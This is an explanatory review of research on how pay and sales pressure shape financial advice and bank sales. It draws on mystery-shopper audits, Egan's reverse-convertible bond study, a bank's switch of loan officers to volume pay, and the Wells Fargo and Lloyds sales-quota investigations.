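Giné and Mazer used mystery shoppers in Ghana, Mexico and Peru to test whether bank employees would tell customers what an account or loan cost. They recruited most of the shoppers from low-income households near the branches. The shoppers made 399 visits about savings accounts and 500 about loans, covering 134 banks, credit unions and other lenders.

*Financial (dis-)information* (Giné and Mazer, 2022), the published version, reports that staff gave information about costs only when shoppers asked, and volunteered less than a third of the total cost. Staff also rarely offered the cheapest product.

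The researchers measured openness as the share of a product's yearly cost that staff mentioned. If an account costs $20 a year, with a $12 maintenance charge and $8 in penalties, an employee who mentions only the maintenance charge scores 60%. In the working paper, staff volunteered an average of 29% of the cost for everyday accounts and 18% for loans. The cost they volunteered had no correlation with the true cost, so a shopper who compared what different banks told her would learn almost nothing about which was cheapest.

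The score is less reliable for Ghana than for the other two countries. The researchers could calculate it only when they could identify the product on offer, and in more than half of visits staff didn't name it. The researchers identified 88% of the savings products in Peru and 70% in Mexico, but only 18% in Ghana.

Mexico required banks that take deposits to offer a basic account with no charge for opening it, making deposits or withdrawing money. Shoppers there asked for an everyday account in 54 visits, and staff offered them the basic one in two of them. Peru and Mexico had much stronger disclosure rules than Ghana, but staff in all three countries behaved similarly.

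Giné and Mazer explain this with a model by Gabaix and Laibson. Suppose one bank pays 2% interest on savings but charges a fee whenever the balance falls too low. A rival pays 1% and has no such fee. Customers who don't know about the fee choose the 2% account and end up paying the fee. Those who know about it also choose the 2% account, but keep their balance high enough to avoid the fee. The rival attracts nobody, so competition gives banks no reason to be open about their fees. An employee who explained the fee to a customer would only teach her how to avoid it.

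The working paper suggests that employers probably rewarded staff for selling the more expensive products, but the published abstract leaves this out. The audit did not vary staff pay, so staff could have kept quiet because of a bonus, a manager's instructions or lack of time.

Lenders may take more care when a customer's bad outcome costs them money, as when a borrower cannot repay, than when they gain from it, as when a saver pays an avoidable fee. In the loan visits, some shoppers asked for loans that would have brought their household debt to 70% of annual income. Lenders who approved these applications cut the amount substantially.

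### Comparing advisers with different pay

These researchers all inferred an adviser's incentives from the products he sold, rather than varying his pay. Some audits have come closer to testing the effect of pay by comparing advisers whose firms earn money in different ways.

For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent mystery shoppers to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advised ordinary investors. Some were securities firms, which trade on the stock exchange themselves and keep the whole commission when a client buys local shares. The others were financial planning firms, which must pass these orders to a broker and share the commission. Planning firms earn more of their income from other products and from fees on the money they manage.

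The researchers counted advice as poor if it consisted only of individual risky securities, such as shares in a few companies. One company's troubles can cause large losses in such a portfolio, and investors on average earn nothing extra for taking that risk. Even a client who enjoys risk would do better with a diversified portfolio of volatile shares. This standard avoids the Boston argument about fees, which would have been hard to apply in Hong Kong because only three funds there tracked the broad market.

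Advisers at securities firms gave this kind of advice in 41% of visits, compared with 25% at planning firms. The gap fits their incentives, since a client who buys several shares generates more commission than one who buys a single fund. But securities firms also provide a cheap service to clients who mostly want to place orders, so their staff may talk about individual shares out of habit. The researchers randomly assigned shoppers to firms, but they could not randomly assign how firms earned money, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of commissions from other differences between the firms.

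The Boston researchers similarly compared brokers with advisers who had a fiduciary duty. Some critics had complained that the original audit mostly tested salespeople and revealed little about professional advisers. In *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a statement to a US congressional event, Schoar (2015) reported that fiduciary advisers gave better and less biased advice. They were less likely than brokers to move clients out of index funds or reinforce their mistaken beliefs. In her 2025 slides, she again describes the effects as stronger for brokers.

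Neither source gives separate figures for the two groups, so the size of the difference is unknown. The Consumer Federation of America (2017), a lobby group defending a US fiduciary rule, presented the 7.5% figure for index funds as a result for non-fiduciary advisers, but Schoar and ideas42 both give it for the whole audit. A fiduciary duty also tends to come with different pay and training, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of the three.

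### Clients who know less

If clients who notice bad advice leave, advisers have a reason to save it for clients who are less likely to notice, and several audits have found signs of this. In India, agents gave worse advice to shoppers who appeared to know less about insurance. An earlier paper on the Mexican visits, *Financial (Dis-)Information: Evidence from an Audit Study in Mexico*, found that staff volunteered little about avoidable fees, especially to shoppers whose script made them seem uninformed.

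The Hong Kong audit tested whether advisers treated women differently from men. Each shopper played a client with high or low confidence, high or low tolerance for risk, and an interest in local or international investments. Advisers at planning firms were more likely to tell women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones. Women who seemed confident or comfortable with risk, or who preferred local investments, were especially likely to get this advice. Securities firms gave worse advice overall but treated men and women alike.

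Bhattacharya and colleagues explain both results with one model. An adviser chooses how far to depart from good advice, which they call *γ*. His commission *m* rises as the advice gets worse, and so does a cost *C*, which could be a penalty or a bad conscience. He collects the commission only if the client stays, which has probability *θ*. He makes his advice worse until the extra commission he can expect equals the extra cost:

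*m*′(*γ*) × *θ* = *C*′(*γ*).

Suppose *γ* is the number of individual shares an adviser recommends in place of a fund. His worry about a penalty is equivalent to losing $10 for the first share, another $20 for the second, another $30 for the third, and so on. An adviser at a securities firm earns $100 per share if the client stays, and he expects 45% of clients to stay. Each share earns him $45 on average, so he recommends four. A planner earns only $40 per share. If he expects 60% of men to stay, each share earns him $24 on average, so he recommends two to a man. If he thinks women are less likely to spot bad advice and expects 85% of them to stay, each share earns him $34 on average, so he recommends three to a woman.

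Stated preferences enter the model through *θ*. A client who says she likes risk is more likely to return to an adviser who suggests risky shares, and by assumption this effect is larger for clients who know less. The adviser therefore gains most by agreeing with a confident client who he thinks knows little, so catering and targeting reinforce each other.

In the model, securities firms treat men and women alike because their clients of both sexes are assumed to have moderate financial knowledge, while the least knowledgeable people go to planners. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not check this assumption among real clients in Hong Kong, though a 2018 survey there found that men scored higher than women on a test of financial knowledge. In US data, the researchers found such a gap among people who paid for professional advice, but no appreciable gap among those who got it free.

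They also considered whether advisers simply disliked confident women who took risks. That should have produced a similar gap at both kinds of firm, but the gap appeared at only one. This is reasonable evidence against prejudice as the main cause, although the two kinds of firm might hire different people. Ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in India, because every adviser had passed a licensing exam.

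A laboratory experiment that Schoar describes in her slides supports the assumption that knowledgeable clients are harder to mislead. Participants from the Boston area watched a randomly chosen video of an adviser arguing for either active or index funds. Those who knew more about finance rated the index advice higher and gave lower ratings to advisers who tried to talk them out of index funds. Those who knew less rated all the advice about equally, and either video could change their minds, so good advice can also help them.

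### First meetings only

Most of these shoppers met an adviser once and left without buying. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that advisers might give better advice at later meetings. They reply that this would explain the gap between men and women only if the advice improved more for women, and that it would not explain why women got worse advice to begin with. It is equally possible that advisers sell more aggressively at later meetings, once a client trusts them.

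The shoppers who applied for loans in Ghana, Mexico and Peru went furthest into the process, but they stopped before signing a contract. Some needed as many as four follow-up visits, including home visits by staff, before a lender offered them one. In the enlarged Boston and New York audit, shoppers said after 70% of visits that they would return to the adviser with their own money, but none had to do so. The audits therefore cannot show how many real clients follow such advice or how much it costs them.

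## Pay and sales records

Unlike audits, sales records cover completed purchases, and some also include what the seller earned. Economists have used these records to compare nearly identical products that earn brokers different amounts, and to follow staff whose pay changed while their colleagues' pay stayed the same.

### Funds and bonds that pay brokers more

When a US broker sells a mutual fund, the client often pays a sales charge called a load, and the broker keeps part of it. Some fund companies also share revenue with brokers. *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013) uses regulatory filings to compare both kinds of payment with the money that clients put into each fund. Funds that paid brokers more attracted more money, particularly when the broker was independent of the fund company. Funds that gave brokers more of the load later performed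 poorly, but revenue sharing did not predict poor performance. One likely reason is that a share of the load rewards only the sale, while revenue sharing often continues for as long as the client stays invested.

Mutual funds differ, however, and some clients may choose an expensive one for its service. A higher fee also affects both the client and the broker. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoided both problems by studying all one-year "reverse convertibles" issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012. These bonds pay a high fixed rate of interest, but may repay the client in a company's shares if the share price falls far enough. The issuing bank pays the broker's commission, so a client comparing two bonds has no reason to prefer the one with the higher commission.

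On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two of these bonds at the same price, both linked to Microsoft's shares on identical terms. One paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. A client who put $10,000 into the 9% bond received $225 less interest, whatever happened to Microsoft's shares. Of that $225, $94 went to her broker, who earned $309 instead of $215, and JPMorgan kept the other $131. Clients bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond as of the 11.25% bond.

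That pair was an extreme case. Egan's earlier draft, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (2014), found more than 100 bonds in such pairs, and clients bought 16% more of the dominated bonds than of the better ones. The better bond would have raised their risk-adjusted returns by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Brokers' commissions averaged 1.12 percentage points higher on the dominated bond, and according to the published article, their fee was typically twice as high.

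Some clients probably never heard of the better bond. But if clients had come across the two bonds at random, the better one would have sold more, because anyone who saw both would have chosen it. Egan therefore concludes that brokers directed clients' search. In the draft's model of this market, giving brokers the same interests as their clients raises returns by 0.8 percentage points. Clients still have to spend time looking for a good product, which costs them an estimated $207 on a $10,000 investment.

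Households that buy reverse convertibles typically have incomes above $100,000 and at least that much in easily accessible savings, so these buyers were not especially poor or vulnerable.

*The Effect of Advisors' Incentives*, a study of a Spanish investment firm, classifies Egan's work and that of Christoffersen and colleagues as analyses of totals for each product. These totals cannot show whether a particular broker could offer both bonds.

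### Loan officers who moved to volume pay

In 2005 a large US bank changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, analysed the results. All the officers had previously earned a fixed salary for judging applications. The bank wanted them to find new borrowers as well, so it cut one group's salaries by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly officers made decisions.

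The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, and it changed pay only for officers on one of them. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004. The records cover more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers over two years, so the researchers could compare each officer's change in behaviour with the change among colleagues still on salary.

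Officers on the new plan made 31% more loans and lent about 15% more per loan, so they lent roughly 50% more in total. They approved a larger share of applications, but did not bring in significantly more or better ones. They lent more than the applicant had requested in 17% of cases, compared with about 3.5% among the other officers. Approved applicants also became about half as likely to withdraw, perhaps partly because officers worked harder to persuade hesitant ones to sign.

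Within a year, 5.2% of the loans made under the new plan were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% of the others, a 24% increase in the default rate. Yet the borrowers' credit scores and interest rates were similar in both groups. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable "soft" information, such as what they learned about a business by interviewing its owner. The officers' own risk ratings had about two-thirds less weight in approval decisions under the new plan.

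As a safeguard, officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if a later review judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. But a reviewer working from the file may miss a doubt that the officer never wrote down. The bank's risk managers noticed the defaults about a year after the plan began, and the bank returned everyone to a salary.

This experiment is strong evidence that paying by volume lowers standards, because the same people behaved differently once their pay changed. The bonus lowered the suitability standard without bringing in extra customers, although Inderst and Ottaviani argue that firms must pay for sales to get staff to look for customers. The experiment is better evidence about careless approval than about misleading clients, because most of these borrowers wanted a loan and the bank bore much of the loss when they defaulted.

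### Commissions that rise at a threshold

Many software companies raise the commission rate as a salesperson's quarterly sales grow. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* gives a representative schedule from a large vendor. A $250,000 sale earns a salesperson 2%, or $5,000, if it is her only sale that quarter, and 24%, or $60,000, if she has more than $6 million of other sales.

She therefore wants to close her deals in the same quarter, and she can offer customers a discount to buy when it suits her. The vendor let its salespeople take 20% off without a manager's approval. If she used this discount to move the sale from a quiet quarter to a busy one, her commission would rise from $5,000 to $48,000, and what the vendor kept after paying it would fall from $245,000 to $152,000.

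Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how often salespeople at a leading vendor did this. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014). For each deal, Larkin worked out what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and this cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

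A reader of Kwak's post, who had 25 years in the industry, blamed managers instead, because they approve the large discounts and press staff to finish deals before the quarter ends. That could explain why everyone discounts at the end of a quarter, but it is a weaker explanation for why discounts follow each salesperson's own commission rate. Kwak points out that the plan may still be worth its cost to the vendor if it makes people work harder.

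In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) found that thresholds can increase effort when staff cannot shift sales between periods. They studied 103 menswear shops in China whose customers walk in and buy on the day. Each shop's team earned a small bonus for reaching a monthly target, and its commission rate rose at the target and at two further thresholds. Average sales rose on the last day of the month if a threshold was within reach. Teams also tended to finish right at the upper thresholds, although the higher rate gave them a reason to keep selling. Kuhn and Yu think the teams treated these thresholds as shared goals.

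The timing of a bonus also affects sales. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships that offered everyone the same bonuses but paid some, chosen at random, in advance. They had to return the money if the dealership missed its target. Paying in advance reduced sales by 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce attributes such losses to a stronger incentive to game the target.

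In Larkin's study, the employer lost money and the customers got a discount. Large companies negotiating over expensive software know what they are paying. When customers are less informed, staff can meet a target at their expense, as many did under Wells Fargo's quotas.

Pay records can also omit incentives that involve no money. Each year, one software vendor admitted the top 10% of its salespeople to a club whose members received a gold star on their business cards, an email from the chief executive and a short holiday. Some salespeople near the cutoff had to choose between closing a deal before the year ended, which improved their chance of admission, and delaying it to earn a larger commission. Larkin estimated from these choices that the average salesperson valued admission at about $27,000.

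### Repeat offenders and their colleagues

A penalty can offset a commission only if the adviser loses something by it. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in BrokerCheck, a public database of customer disputes and disciplinary events. The records covered about 1.2 million people, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

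About half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. Egan and colleagues found in an April 2016 draft that 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again, within a year according to PLANADVISER. So out of every 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs and 22 found new ones, leaving roughly 72 in the industry. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

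The firms that hired these advisers had more misconduct and paid less. Misconduct was also more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties with older, less educated and richer populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who will not check an adviser's record, while others use a clean reputation to attract those who will. Firms might also overlook a bad record because much of the money advisers manage follows them when they move, according to *Misconduct and market implications* (2026).

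Misconduct may also spread between colleagues. In a 2015 draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham report that after regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, a firm notorious for fraud, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. This could also happen if dishonest people choose to work together, so in the published version (2018) the researchers studied mergers, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen.

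Researchers compared branches of the same merged firm. An adviser became more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues at his branch had a history of it. In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, they add that honest colleagues rarely have the opposite effect. A firm-wide pay plan cannot easily explain a difference between branches, so advisers seem to learn some misconduct from one another. They might be learning that nobody gets caught, or learning better ways to exploit their existing pay plan.

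Neither study compares advisers who are paid differently. They show that penalties for misconduct are often weak and that the workplace affects misconduct, but not how much of it is due to commissions.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

If commissions tempt advisers to recommend funds they know are poor, we would expect them to avoid those funds when investing their own money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this in Canada and found that advisers typically invest much as their clients do. According to a 2018 manuscript of the study, two firms supplied the trading records of 3,276 advisers and nearly 490,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commissions, had no fiduciary duty and could recommend funds from any company.

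| | Advisers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly charge of the funds they bought | 2.43% | 2.36% |
| Share of money in passive funds, such as index funds | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Past-year performance rank of funds bought (100 = best) | 63 | 60 |
| Value traded each year, as a share of a non-retirement account | 52% | 34% |

Advisers received commissions on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them. Even so, both advisers and their clients earned about three percentage points a year less than passive investments with similar risk. The advisers had more concentrated portfolios than their clients and chased past returns slightly more.

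Advisers influenced what their clients bought. When an adviser died, retired or left, the firm usually transferred all his clients to one colleague. Before the transfer, about 1% of a client's purchases matched something the future adviser bought at around the same time. Afterwards, that share rose more than fourfold.

Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers buy poor funds themselves to persuade clients to buy them. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them. Advisers with large portfolios of their own, who had the most to lose from this tactic, invested more like their clients than other advisers did. An adviser using the tactic would have no reason to buy a poor fund for himself alone, yet the average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients exactly.

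The most convincing evidence comes from more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. They had no clients left to persuade, but most kept accounts at their old firm and continued to buy actively managed funds with high past returns. The funds they bought were as expensive, relative to others of the same type, as before.

The study also conflicts with some of the audit evidence on which clients advisers target. Clients who reported moderate or high financial knowledge paid higher fees than those who reported little. One would expect the opposite if these advisers gave their worst advice to uninformed clients.

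The bad advice these advisers gave was mostly honest error. A fiduciary duty or a ban on commissions would not change what such an adviser recommends, because he already gives clients the advice he follows himself. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain and suggest better training or screening of advisers.

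Sincere belief explains some kinds of bad advice better than others. An adviser can honestly think that a skilled manager will beat the market, but not that a bond paying 9% is better than an otherwise identical one paying 11.25%, though he may not know that the second bond exists. It is also hard to see why New England loan officers' beliefs would have changed in the same month as their pay. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest. Their earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. They also cite Levitt and Syverson's finding that US estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more.

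### How pay could produce sincere bad advice

Commissions may determine who becomes an adviser and who stays one. Suppose 100 honest people enter the profession. Half believe in active funds, which pay a 5% commission, and half believe in index funds, which pay none. When a client invests $23,500 (the median account in the Canadian study), an adviser who believes in active funds earns $1,175 and one who believes in index funds earns nothing. After a few years, almost everyone left in the profession believes in active funds. These advisers follow their own advice and wouldn't change it if their pay changed, but because of the commission, few clients hear about index funds.

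Linnainmaa and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, in which firms deliberately hire people who will give "sincere, but expensive, advice". They doubt that it applies to their two firms, where the advisers were closer to franchisees and the firms checked little beyond their licences. But clients can select advisers instead. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being in business a year later, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. If anything, advisers with expensive, concentrated portfolios had more clients than those with cheap, well-diversified ones.

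Advisers might also persuade themselves that active funds do well, since people who earn their living from these funds have good reason to notice the successful ones and forget the rest. The Canadian records offer little evidence that this happens on the job. People who had invested with the firm before becoming advisers chased returns slightly less afterwards, and their fees barely changed. New advisers also did not move towards more expensive funds over their first ten years. However, some of these people had been clients or junior employees of the firm, so they could have adopted its beliefs before they advised anyone.

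If selection is the main cause, measuring the effect of changing one adviser's pay will underestimate how pay affects the profession. He will keep recommending what he believes in, while changing everyone's pay would gradually bring in people with different beliefs. Commission bans, such as those Australia and Britain introduced in 2012 and 2013, could therefore take years to have their full effect.

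### What the client heard

The data don't show whether a broker who sold JPMorgan's 9% bond lied about the better bond, kept quiet about it or had never heard of it. Lying or keeping quiet would be manipulation, but not knowing about the better bond might be an honest mistake. Similarly, the loan records show that officers often lent more than applicants had requested, but not who suggested the larger amount.

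Misconduct records are more direct evidence of what advisers told clients, because they include disputes in which clients accused their advisers. But clients often do not recognise bad advice, and the 7% figure leaves out misconduct that nobody reported.

Regulators can ask firms about individual sales. InvestmentNews' *SEC blasts B-Ds over sales of reverse convertibles* (2011) describes an SEC examination of 11 brokerage firms that sold complex products of the kind Egan studied. The SEC found that the firms may have steered clients into unsuitable products and that some had charged too much.

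## Investigations of bank sales quotas

Sales records rarely show what staff told customers or why, but investigators can interview staff and read emails written without an inquiry in mind. One of the fullest such inquiries was by Wells Fargo's independent directors, who published their report in April 2017, after the bank had settled with US authorities over accounts that customers never authorised. The directors' law firm conducted 100 interviews, searched more than 35 million documents and reviewed 1,341 files on employees who were dismissed or resigned over sales misconduct.

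The directors had a stake in the findings because they had overseen the bank during the scandal and some shareholders were demanding legal action. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network and receives much of the blame, declined to be interviewed. For both reasons, the directors' account of who knew what calls for some caution. Their description of how the quotas worked is easier to trust because it draws on the bank's own emails and data as well as interviews.

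### Targets, rankings and fear of dismissal

Wells Fargo wanted each customer to hold several of its products, such as checking and savings accounts and credit cards, and it generally raised its sales targets every year. Senior managers often knew that the targets were out of reach. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half of the regions to meet them. The bank passed the targets down to its branches and measured employees at every level against them.

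Employees could check their progress on scorecards updated daily, and "Motivator" reports ranked districts against one another. In Los Angeles and Arizona, some senior managers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Daily targets rose each January for the "Jump into January" campaign. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed a line, and each manager had to run past them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

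Bad sales also raised later targets. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts in a year, 200 of which nobody wants, and the bank raises its target to 10% above that total. If customers still want only 800 accounts, the branch now has to open 300 unwanted ones. After another 10% increase, it has to open 410. Regional managers complained about this repeatedly, but senior managers thought they were just bargaining for easier targets.

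Staff could earn tiered bonuses, but those who explained their misconduct to the bank's investigators mentioned sales pressure far more often than bonuses. The directors acknowledge that these explanations may be partly self-serving, since pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed. However, one of the bank's investigators wrote in 2004 that employees believed they could not meet their goals without cheating, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs.

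Witnesses told the law firm that managers sometimes dismissed or transferred people for missing targets, but the firm could not establish how many. Employees' fear of losing their jobs may have mattered more than how many actually lost them. If an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of losing her job for missing her quota and a 10% chance of losing it for faking some accounts, the threat of dismissal for cheating will not deter her, because she thinks missing the quota is riskier.

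### From unneeded products to unauthorised accounts

The misconduct ranged from pushing products that customers did not need to forging their consent. The files do not show that each employee progressed from milder to more serious misconduct, but each kind made it easier to record a sale.

Some staff talked customers into products they did not need. Arizona rose from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings within two years. One manager there complained that district managers taught branches to invent customer needs so they could open several accounts on the same day. Elsewhere, employees presented debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. These customers agreed only because staff had misled them. Many witnesses recalled that Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the sales targets, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

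Other staff asked people who would say yes as a favour. For its Jump into January sales campaign, the bank encouraged employees to list friends and relatives as prospects. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18, a husband with 21, a brother with 14 and a father with 4.

Finally, some staff opened accounts or ordered debit cards for existing customers without asking them. One banker said her manager had told her to confirm customers' consent only after opening their accounts. From early 2008 to early 2016, 39% of all sales misconduct allegations were about selling a product without consent.

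The bank checked the quality of new accounts by tracking the share that customers put money into, but staff learned to fake that too. At one time, a banker received credit for a new account only if it held $100. Some bankers moved the money from another of the customer's accounts, or deposited their own and later withdrew it. Consultants identified about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have opened without permission and funded in this way between May 2011 and July 2015. The true number may be lower, since the consultants could not confirm each case.

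A sales quota is meant to reward staff for getting customers' consent, but Wells Fargo could only count records of consent, which its staff could create themselves. A commissioned broker has less opportunity to fake consent, because a client will usually notice if someone spends her savings on a fund she never chose, while an empty checking account is much easier to overlook.

Employees accused a district manager of directing misconduct in only nine of the 1,341 files, though junior staff often blamed their branch managers. The law firm did not choose these files at random, so they cannot show how common each kind of misconduct was, but they do show how it spread. For instance, an East Coast manager had learned misleading sales techniques while working on the West Coast. This fits Dimmock and colleagues' finding that financial advisers pick up misconduct from new coworkers.

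The best evidence that higher targets caused worse sales comes from comparing January, when the bank's targets were higher, with other months. From 2008 onwards, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month. Staff also held back some December accounts to count them in January, but that alone would not explain why a larger share stayed empty.

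The longer trend is consistent with this but harder to interpret. The share of accounts with money in them fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as targets became harder to meet, then rose above 95% by 2016. The bank eased its targets slightly from 2013 but also began to watch its staff more closely, so either change could explain the recovery.

The unfunded accounts barely raised the average number of products per customer household, the figure that senior managers were anxious to protect. Removing every unfunded account opened between May 2011 and July 2015 would have lowered the average by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14.

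### Why the controls failed

Wells Fargo banned this conduct in writing and trained its staff in sales ethics. It dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept the sales targets, so their replacements faced much the same pressure.

Senior managers found the dismissals reassuring. About 1% of branch network staff lost their jobs over sales violations each year, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the figure covered only staff the bank had caught. In one large inquiry, the bank used a threshold of 50 suspicious phone-number changes in three months to identify possible offenders.

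Managers also thought customers were not being harmed. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts automatically within 60 to 90 days, and a later analysis found that only 1.7% of them had incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. Until 2015, many executives counted only such charges as harm and ignored the misuse of customers' personal information. The low cost also gave many customers little reason to notice the accounts or complain.

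The bank's internal auditors rated its controls "effective" because the bank was finding and dismissing offenders. In 2012 the auditors concluded that measures of customer service and sales quality adequately balanced the sales incentives in the pay plans. They mainly read the plans and did not interview the bankers paid under them.

The 2004 investigator recommended that the bank reduce or remove individual sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer staff for sales misconduct after they revised their incentives. The investigator's report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others, but there is no evidence that anyone passed its recommendations further up. In 2012 a project team told Tolstedt's leadership group to stop raising the goals. The bank lowered them slightly for 2013, but they were still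 unachievable.

The board knew less than the managers did. In May 2015 its risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed for sales violations. Managers reported 230, a figure from a single inquiry that had begun in Southern California. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations across the branch network in 2013 and another 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but managers removed it during a call, and none of the participants the law firm interviewed could remember why. The directors first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements of September 2016.

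### Customer surveys

Stumpf also relied on customer surveys, which had been favourable for years. But part of staff bonuses depended on customer-experience scores, and some staff avoided surveys of customers who might give low scores by entering false phone numbers or replacing customers' email addresses with their own. At one branch, the manager and her staff removed the phone numbers of at least 192 customers.

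Making unhappy customers unreachable can raise a satisfaction score a good deal without improving anyone's experience. If 20 out of 100 customers are unhappy and staff make 15 of those 20 unreachable, measured satisfaction rises from 80% to 94%. The directors did not estimate how much false contact details affected the bank's overall scores. Surveys without false contact details would also have missed some of the problem, because a customer who does not know about an unauthorised account can be sincerely satisfied.

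In a May 2015 email, Stumpf defended the bank by pointing out that about two-thirds of the dismissed employees had only gamed its monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. He did not seem to consider that they had tampered with evidence he relied on.

### Lloyds: salaries that fell with sales

In December 2013 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined two banks in the Lloyds group £28 million over how they rewarded branch advisers who sold insurance and investments. The penalty was for weak controls from January 2010 to March 2012, so the regulator did not need to prove how many customers had bought unsuitable products. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes the incentives in unusual detail.

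Lloyds tied advisers' basic salaries to their sales. At Lloyds TSB branches, a typical mid-level adviser earned £33,706 a year. From 2011, if he stayed below 90% of his target for nine months, the bank could cut his salary to £25,927, or to about £18,200 if it moved him down two levels. It demoted about one in seven Lloyds TSB advisers that year. The bank had dropped an earlier, harsher version of this rule in 2004 after reviewing how it treated customers. When it brought automatic demotion back, it did not consider why it had dropped the earlier rule.

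Bonuses had a sharp threshold, like those that led software salespeople to shift deals between quarters. An adviser earned no bonus for the month at 99% of his target and £420 at 100%. If he also qualified for an additional bonus, the sale that brought him to 100% earned him £980.

The scheme also encouraged advisers to steer customers towards insurance. The group earned an average commission of £600 on an insurance policy and £60 on a regular investment plan. Advisers at its Halifax and Bank of Scotland branches received 23 times as many points for each pound of insurance premium as for each pound of regular investment. Lloyds TSB's insurance sales rose by 65% over the period and its investment sales fell by 54%. Demand for investments had also fallen after the financial crisis, so incentives were not the only cause.

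To receive a bonus, an adviser had to pass a quality test that Lloyds called the "risk gateway". Until July 2011, the Lloyds TSB version counted every unchecked sale as suitable. An adviser who made 100 sales scored 98% even if reviewers checked only two and rejected both. Selling more could also improve her overall result, because the test treated the number of sales as a sign of competence. At Lloyds TSB, 229 advisers received a bonus at least once when every sale that reviewers had checked was unsuitable or potentially unsuitable, though in some cases reviewers may have checked only one sale.

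Reviewers at Lloyds TSB checked only about 4% of insurance sales between December 2010 and December 2011. If a bad sale had a 4% chance of being checked, and the check always caught it, the penalty would have to be £24,500 to offset a £980 bonus. Lloyds took back the points for sales that proved unsuitable, but an adviser could replace them by selling something else before the deadline. The managers who supervised advisers also earned bonuses on their teams' sales.

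After the regulator's visit, Halifax examined 31 advisers who had been close to demotion in May 2011 and escaped it by selling more in June. It had concerns about four. One owed the bank nearly £5,000 in bonuses that it had paid him in advance. In the last week of the quarter, he sold himself and his wife insurance that they apparently could not afford. Sales to relatives counted towards the target, which gave him much the same incentive as the Wells Fargo manager whose family held 81 accounts.

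Lloyds also began to review sales by the 420 advisers it considered riskiest. Early results suggested that 54% of these sales were potentially unsuitable, but the bank expected the figure to fall to 14% once it had spoken to the customers. The rate for all advisers was probably lower still. The gap between the two figures shows how unreliable a paper file can be as evidence of bad advice.

### What Canadian bank staff report

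Bank staff can feel pressure to sell even when their bonuses are small. In late 2024 two Canadian regulators, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), surveyed people who sold mutual funds in the Ontario branches of five large banks, and CIRO (2025) announced the results the following July. Bonuses, profit-sharing and other variable pay made up 10% of the average respondent's pay, according to OSC and CIRO's *Sales Culture Concerns at Five of Canada’s Bank-Affiliated Dealers*. Even so, 68% of the 2,863 respondents felt sales pressure at least sometimes, and 35% felt it often or always.

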